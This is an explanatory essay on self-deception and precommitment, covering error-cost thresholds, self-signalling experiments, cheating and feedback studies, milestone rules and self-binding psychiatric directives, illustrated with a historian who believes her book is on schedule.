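The simulation did not force the characters to respect the boundaries they wrote, and the study did not test whether they did. The study therefore cannot show whether a sentence such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy" worked as a commitment. Ng and colleagues suggest comparing the revisions with the characters' earlier actions and with the model's later behavior outside the simulation.

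## Setting limits on self-deception

The simulated characters could write boundaries against self-deception, but nothing in their world enforced them. The historian, who keeps telling herself that the book is on schedule, has a similar problem. She has to decide how much contrary evidence should make her stop believing this, and someone or something has to notice when the evidence reaches that point.

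An internal threshold could depend on her beliefs, burdens or self-image. For example, she might admit the delay once she can no longer explain away her page counts. An external threshold could depend on events, other people or an earlier arrangement. One example is a date on which her publisher asks to see four finished chapters.

### How much evidence it should take

Mele argues that whether a wish biases belief depends on how harmful different mistakes would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his explanation follows work by the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman, who argued that people testing a hypothesis mainly try to avoid harmful mistakes.

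Suppose the historian is deciding whether to accept that the book is on schedule. Let p be her credence that it is, a the cost of accepting the claim if it is false, and b the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pb. She does better to accept it when (1 − p)a is less than pb, which means

p > a / (a + b)

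If wrongly rejecting the claim would be four times as bad for her as wrongly accepting it, she should accept it at any credence above 0.2. If wrongly accepting it would be four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, she needs a credence above 0.8.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and hopes that its maker does not exploit farmers. No other chocolate gives him as much pleasure, so he would lose a lot by wrongly giving it up and very little by wrongly trusting the maker. If he rates these losses at 4 and 1, he will go on trusting the maker until his credence that it does not exploit farmers falls below 0.2. But suppose he works for an organisation that promotes fair trade, and would lose his credibility if he ate chocolate made by exploiting farmers. If this raises the loss from wrongly trusting the maker to 6, his threshold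 rises to 0.6. He wants the maker to be innocent as much as before, but he now needs much better evidence to go on trusting it.

The rule also covers beliefs that people do not want. Someone who dreads a house fire may believe on weak evidence that she has left a burner on, because wrongly thinking it is off could destroy her home, while wrongly thinking it is on only sends her back to the kitchen. If she treats the first error as 99 times as bad as the second, she will accept that the burner is off only when her credence is above 0.99.

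This is a sensible guide to action. A person who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent has not deceived herself, since she still thinks it will probably stay dry. Josh could also keep eating the chocolate with a credence of 0.25 that it is untainted, knowing that its maker probably exploits farmers. Mele treats belief as a credence above 0.5, so on his view Josh would not believe that the chocolate was untainted. The costs therefore explain self-deception only if they affect what a person thinks as well as what she does. They could do this, for example, by affecting when she stops looking for evidence. If the historian checks her page counts only until she feels able to carry on, she will stop early when she needs little reassurance. Later she may remember only that she checked and found the book on schedule.

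Present bias can lower the threshold further. Suppose the two errors are equally bad, at 4 each, so the threshold should be 0.5. If she wrongly believes the book is on schedule, the harm comes next year, but if she wrongly admits a delay, she feels the distress today. With β at 0.6, she counts the later harm as only 2.4, and her threshold falls to 2.4 / 6.4, or about 0.38.

A low threshold may still matter less than a biased reading of the evidence. Mele describes a husband who has long had good reason to trust his wife. Now she often comes home late and finds excuses to go out after dinner, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with another man. Mele notes that the stronger a person perceives the evidence against a belief to be, the harder the belief is to keep. Suppose the husband's credence that she is faithful starts at 0.95, and each new piece of evidence is three times as likely if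 she is having an affair as if she is not. Three pieces lower his credence to 0.41, and a fourth lowers it to 0.19. Lowering his threshold for belief from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore lets him keep the belief for only one more piece. But if he treats each piece as only one and a half times as likely if she is having an affair, his credence won't fall below 0.2 until the eleventh piece.

Bermúdez objects that a person can meet all the conditions of an error-cost account and still not deceive herself. Mele and the philosopher Eric Funkhouser reply that so many factors affect belief that nobody should expect a complete explanation of every case. Others think emotion explains part of what the account leaves out, since people may be more prone to deceive themselves when the evidence is ambiguous and they doubt they could cope with the truth. Researchers can still test the account's prediction that people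 become more accurate when mistakes would harm them more.

### What people learn from their own statements

An account based only on the consequences of errors leaves out the effect of hearing oneself make a claim. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe a gathering of doctoral students that one of the two researchers attended. A student who had nothing to show for about six years of work announced that she would complete her dissertation within the year. A friend remarked with a smile that she was never going to finish it, and she threw her sherry in his face. Her own announcements may have convinced her. Or she may have known that her prospects were poor, but felt compelled to claim otherwise and resented him for saying so.

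Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what a person says and does, although she cannot observe it directly. Stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief is what she feels convinced of afterwards. She attempts to deceive herself when her statement does not match her deep belief, and she succeeds if her experienced belief then matches the statement.

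In their model, one part of the mind chooses an action and another interprets it, without access to the motives behind it. Unlike the models with a series of temporal selves, this one does not need the person to forget anything. The value of an action x is

V(x) = u(x) + λE(v | x)

where u(x) is what the action brings by itself, given her deep belief. E(v | x) is the value of the good or bad news about herself that she can infer from having done x, and λ is the weight she gives to this news. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call the process self-signalling.

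The result depends on how much she allows for her own motives. If she takes her statements at face value, every attempt at self-deception succeeds. If she allows fully for her motives, she discounts the statements, which limits how much they reassure her, but she may go on making them anyway. Suppose she would otherwise give herself an even chance of finishing on time. If she always says that she will finish, whatever her deep belief, her statement is no evidence, and her credence stays at 0.5. But if she ever said that she would not finish, she would have no reason to doubt it, and her credence would fall to 0. So she keeps saying that she will finish, to avoid that drop.

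Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think motivated bias alone cannot explain why people get so upset when someone challenges their self-deception, or how an attempt at self-deception can fail. They also argue that in the cold-water experiment, whatever led the students to shift their tolerance must have registered both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they were aiming to last. Mele could reply, as he did about recorded voices, that a mental process can register a difference without the person believing anything about it.

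### An experiment with random guesses

To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 100 Korean characters to 85 students at Princeton University who could not read them. The students classified each character as more male-like or more female-like and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned 2 cents for each answer that matched the majority of an earlier group.

The students then saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would be male-like or female-like, and after seeing it they classified it again. They earned 2 cents for each correct guess or classification, but did not learn how they had done until the end. There was also a $40 bonus for the three best performers, based on the accuracy of classifications for some students and of guesses for others.

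Nobody could guess better than chance, because the order was random. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-like character could still call it male and feel that she had guessed correctly. Calling it male did not make her guess correct, because the earlier group had already settled the answer, and it probably lost her 2 cents.

The model predicts when she will do this. Let c be the value to her of a correct classification and g the value of a correct guess, including any effect on her hopes of the bonus. Suppose the character is clearly female-like and she makes full allowance for her motives. Calling it male loses her c. Calling it female would prove that her guess was wrong, whereas if she confirms every guess, she can keep a credence of 0.5 that this one was right. She therefore confirms it if 0.5λg is more than c, or

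λ > 2c / g

If she values a correct guess three times as much as a correct classification, she will confirm every guess when λ is above 2/3, even though this does not raise her confidence.

People also change their minds about ambiguous shapes for no particular reason, so as a baseline Mijović-Prelec and Prelec counted how often students changed a classification that had agreed with their guess. The table gives both kinds of change as a share of all trials.

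| What the $40 bonus rewarded | Changed to match the guess | Changed away from the guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifications | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

Some of the difference might come from a tendency to repeat an answer one has just given. But that tendency should affect both groups, so it does not easily explain why the difference was more than twice as large when the bonus rewarded guesses.

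Thirty students showed a very strong bias towards confirming their guesses, 20 showed a moderate bias and 35 showed no clear bias. The strongly biased students were the most accurate at first, matching the earlier group 66.2 per cent of the time, but this fell to 62.8 per cent once they were also guessing. The other two groups lost no accuracy.

The bias seems to have reassured students only up to a point. Unbiased students confirmed 53 per cent of their guesses, moderately biased students 63 per cent and strongly biased students 76 per cent. Their average confidence was 3.08, 3.32 and 2.92 respectively, but these differences were small enough to be chance. A better measure is how much each student's confidence rose between the two stages when she confirmed a guess. This rise was greatest for students who confirmed about 65 per cent of their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that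 a success rate of 60 per cent can escape notice, but that students know 80 per cent is too good to be true.

The credibility formula shows a similar limit. If 50 of a student's 100 guesses are right and she confirms all of those plus 15 wrong ones, each confirmation has a credibility of 50/65, or about 0.77. Credibility falls to 0.66 when she confirms 76 guesses in total, and to 0.5 when she confirms all 100. Likewise, the historian could hide only so many letters before her later self stopped believing her.

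This limit did not stop the strongly biased students. Only the top three would win the bonus, so anyone who admitted to an average success rate would have had to give up hope of winning it. These students also confirmed their guesses faster than they had first classified the same characters. Searching each character for features that fitted their guess should have taken longer, so Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suspect that the students were suppressing evidence. But they did not measure what the students knew about their own bias, so the explanation based on awareness remains a conjecture.

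### Cheating and self-image

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that self-image limits dishonesty. In their theory, many people cheat when they can, but only as much as lets them still think of themselves as honest. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015) cites a photocopying study that fits this idea. People rarely reported no copies, but they often reported fewer than they had made.

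In Mazar and colleagues' best-known experiment, some students tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others tried to recall ten books they had read in high school. They then took a test on which some of them could overstate their scores. Among those who could cheat, the students who had tried to recall the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer problems on average than those who had tried to recall books. In 2018, Verschuere and colleagues published a replication by 25 laboratories. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories, the commandments group claimed 0.11 more problems than the books group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

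The replication is strong evidence against using a moral reminder to keep people within a limit. It is weaker evidence about whether self-image limits cheating at all, since people might have such a limit without a reminder affecting it. Moderate cheating is also ambiguous evidence for a self-image limit, because people may hold back for fear that a very high score would look suspicious to others.

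Chance and colleagues' own results are mixed. They gave 71 people a ten-question general knowledge test and paid 25 cents for each correct answer. About half the participants had the answers printed at the bottom of the page, with instructions that allowed them to check their answers as they went but asked them to do their own work. This group reported an average score of 7.89, compared with 4.51 for those without the answers. Excluding perfect scores, the group's average was still 6.20, which suggests that many people cheated a little. But 44 per cent of the group reported a perfect score, and nobody in the other group did. If self-image limited cheating, the limit does not seem to have stopped many of them from reporting a perfect score.

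The ambiguous instructions may have helped them. When 65 other people read a description of the experiment, they rated the behaviour 6.98 on a scale from 1 (definitely not cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating), so a participant could plausibly have told herself that she had only checked her answers. A limit that depends on how a person describes her own behaviour will shift when she finds a kinder description. If the historian has promised herself never to abandon a chapter, she can always stop working on it and say that she is letting it rest.

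### Correction by feedback

Chance and colleagues mainly wanted to know what people would believe about themselves after cheating. The participants took three more tests without an answer key. Before each test, they looked over the questions and predicted their score, and afterwards they marked their own answers. In a second experiment, with 148 people, the group with the answer key got another one for the third test. The table shows how these groups did.

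| Group with the answer key | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted score | 6.28 | 5.72 | 5.53 |
| First experiment: actual score | 4.94 | 5.06 | 5.11 |
| Second experiment: predicted score | 6.06 | 6.95 (with answers) | 5.75 |
| Second experiment: actual score | 5.55 | 7.46 (with answers) | 5.28 |

In the first experiment, after cheating, people overestimated their score on the next test by 1.34 points, then by 0.66 and 0.42 on the two tests after that. The last overestimate could have been random variation, so Chance and colleagues conclude that two disappointing results had corrected the false belief. In the second experiment, people overestimated their final score by 0.47 points after another opportunity to cheat, and the researchers conclude that this opportunity had revived the belief.

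The evidence for the revival is weaker than this suggests. An error of 0.42 counts as a full recovery in the first experiment and one of 0.47 counts as a relapse in the second, mainly because the first group had 36 people and the second had 80, and a small error is easier to distinguish from chance in a larger group. The results show fairly clearly that the overestimate shrank with feedback, but not that the second answer key brought it back.

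It is also uncertain how much of the overestimate was self-deception. Someone who reads an answer may honestly feel that she would have known it, and nobody who has used an answer key can be sure what she would have scored without it. Chance and colleagues found some evidence of a motive. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about the tendency to deceive oneself overestimated their second score by more, but the tendency to impress others was not related to overestimation. In an earlier experiment, published in 2011, people overestimated their scores even when they were paid for accurate predictions.

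There are also questions about the data, because researchers have alleged that someone manipulated data in several other papers by Francesca Gino, one of Chance's co-authors. Gino and Ariely, another co-author, also worked on a 2012 paper about honesty that its journal retracted in 2021 over evidence of fabricated data. Both deny fabricating any. On the website Many Co-Authors, which records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, Chance, Ariely and Michael Norton state that Gino did not collect the data for either of these experiments. The entry does not record whether anyone still has the data needed to reproduce the results. None of this is evidence of a fault in the 2015 paper, but its findings would be more secure if an independent group replicated them.

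The effect of feedback may also fade. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) reports an experiment in which people received some feedback on how well they had done on an intelligence test. Good news had a lasting effect on their beliefs about their performance, but much of the effect of bad news had gone a month later. People also recalled good and bad feedback differently, and rewarding them for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

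Sawa and colleagues' experiments left open whether people forget bad news because they want to. The effect of Zimmermann's reward for accuracy suggests that they partly do, since the reward should not have helped much if bad news simply left a weaker memory. The effect also fits the error-cost rule, because a false belief could mean losing the reward. However, the reward may just have made people think harder, so the evidence for a motive is good but not conclusive.

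Repeated feedback does not always end self-deception. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, 2022) studied managers who repeatedly competed for large rewards and learned each time how they compared with the others. The managers still made overconfident predictions and remembered their past results as better than they had been, and the same individuals tended to do both. Chance's participants predicted their next score shortly after marking the last test, so they had little time to forget a bad result. The managers had longer between results, which may be why they stayed overconfident.

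The historian should therefore act on bad news while it is fresh, or at least write it down. Suppose she will stop if her credence that she can finish falls below 0.5. A harsh report from her editor lowers it from 0.7 to 0.45, but if she puts off the decision for a month, her credence may drift back to 0.65 without new evidence.

### Why a deceived self stops too late

Suppose finishing a chapter would be worth 10 to the historian and would take effort worth 3.5. She should stop if her chance of success is below 0.35. If she has convinced herself that her chance is 0.15 higher than it is, she will stop only when the true chance is below 0.20. At a true chance of 0.25, she thinks it is 0.40 and expects to gain 0.5 by continuing, but her actual expected loss is 1.

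If she knew the size of her error, she could correct for it by stopping whenever her estimate fell below 0.50. But if her self-deception succeeds, she believes her estimate is accurate and sees no need to correct it. National Geographic's *People don't know when they're lying to themselves* makes a similar point about the 2011 experiment by Chance and colleagues. People knew they sometimes behaved dishonestly, but did not know they could convincingly lie to themselves about it. For the same reason, Soares's confidence that he could back out of his false deadline is weak evidence that he could.

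She could instead adopt a rule that does not depend on her estimate, such as stopping after two missed milestones. Suppose there are two milestones, and her chance of meeting each is the same as her chance of finishing the chapter. If that chance is 0.5, she will miss both 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the time and stop when she should have continued. If it is 0.3, she will miss both 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time and rightly stop.

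| True chance of success | What she should do | What she does on her own estimate | How often the milestone rule stops her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Continue | Continues | 25% |
| 0.3 | Stop | Continues | 49% |
| 0.22 | Stop | Continues | 61% |
| 0.15 | Stop | Stops | 72% |

The rule can do worse than her own inflated estimate. Suppose half her chapters have a true chance of 0.5, where continuing gains 1.5, and half have a true chance of 0.3, where continuing loses 0.5. If she always continues, she gains 0.5 on average. With the rule, she gains only about 0.44, because she gives up too many good chapters to avoid small losses on bad ones. But if the bad chapters have a true chance of 0.22, continuing each one loses 1.3. Always continuing then gains only 0.10 on average, while the rule gains about 0.31. So an outside rule is most useful when self-deception would lead her to persist with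 something that does serious damage.

She can reduce the false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If she set ten smaller milestones and stopped after missing at least seven, she would wrongly stop about 17 per cent of the time if her chance of meeting each one was 0.5, and rightly stop about 65 per cent of the time if it was 0.3. But she would find out later, after putting in more of the effort the rule was supposed to save.

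Another option is for her colleague to review a chapter after two missed milestones. Suppose he can tell which chapters are worth continuing. If bad chapters have a 0.3 chance of meeting each milestone, she keeps all the good ones and drops 49 per cent of the bad ones, for an average payoff of about 0.62. That is 0.12 more than she gets by always continuing. She needs a review only 37 per cent of the time, so the arrangement is worthwhile if each review reduces her payoff by less than about 0.33.

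These figures apply only if missing one milestone does not make her more likely to miss the next. If a single illness makes her miss both, the two misses are not independent evidence that the chapter is failing. She must also be unable to reinterpret the milestones. She could interpret "Make good progress on chapter three" as freely as the students interpreted their ambiguous characters. A milestone like "Give my assistant forty transcribed letters by 1 March" gives her very little freedom, and the assistant will notice if the letters do not arrive.

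### Letting someone else declare the limit

Some people with severe mental illness make such an arrangement through a self-binding directive, in which a person who is well asks her clinicians to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. These directives may be particularly useful to people with bipolar disorder, because during a manic episode they can feel better than ever and see no need for treatment. A directive can describe how the person's own episodes usually begin, such as with sleeping three hours a night and spending large sums.

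Clinicians, rather than the patient, decide whether the conditions have been met, because the illness may have affected her judgement. In the Netherlands, where the law provides for these directives, a court has to authorise compulsory treatment. Outsiders can make mistakes too, but they are unlikely to make the same ones as the patient.

Many people who might use such directives support them. Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed responses to a UK online survey from 565 people with bipolar disorder and found that 82 per cent were in favour. Of these, 89 per cent said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents had chosen to take part and were considering a hypothetical document, so the result may not hold for everyone with the disorder. Such surveys also mostly reach people when they are well, so they provide less evidence of how people would feel about the directive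 while refusing treatment.

Trials of related documents are encouraging. In 2022, Tinland and colleagues published a French trial with 394 people who had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related condition. Some were offered help writing down their wishes for future care from a trained worker who had experienced mental illness. Over the next year, 27 per cent of them were compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 40 per cent of the others. These documents recorded preferences but did not have to authorise treatment that the person later refused. The benefit may have come from better planning or from the worker's support, so the trial does not show that binding oneself helps.

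One objection is that a patient who refuses treatment may have changed her mind for good reasons. When she signed the directive, she knew what past episodes had been like but not what this one would be like, and a clinician could mistake a reasonable refusal for a symptom. Critics also worry that families or hospitals could press people to sign, and some human rights advocates oppose all compulsory psychiatric treatment, even if the patient requested it in advance. Supporters reply that ignoring the directive also overrides the patient, because it gives more weight to what she says during an episode than to what she decided when well.

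The risk of a false alarm depends on the signs she chooses. Suppose she has an episode in 5 per cent of weeks, and sleeps very little in 80 per cent of those weeks and in 10 per cent of ordinary ones. When she sleeps very little, the chance of an episode is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30. If she thinks wrongful compulsory treatment would be three times as bad as a wrongful delay, the error-cost rule gives a threshold of 0.75, so poor sleep alone should not be enough to justify treatment. If unusual spending is an equally good sign and independent of her sleep, the two together raise the chance to about 0.77, just above the threshold. She can therefore write in the directive that her clinicians should act only when they see both signs.
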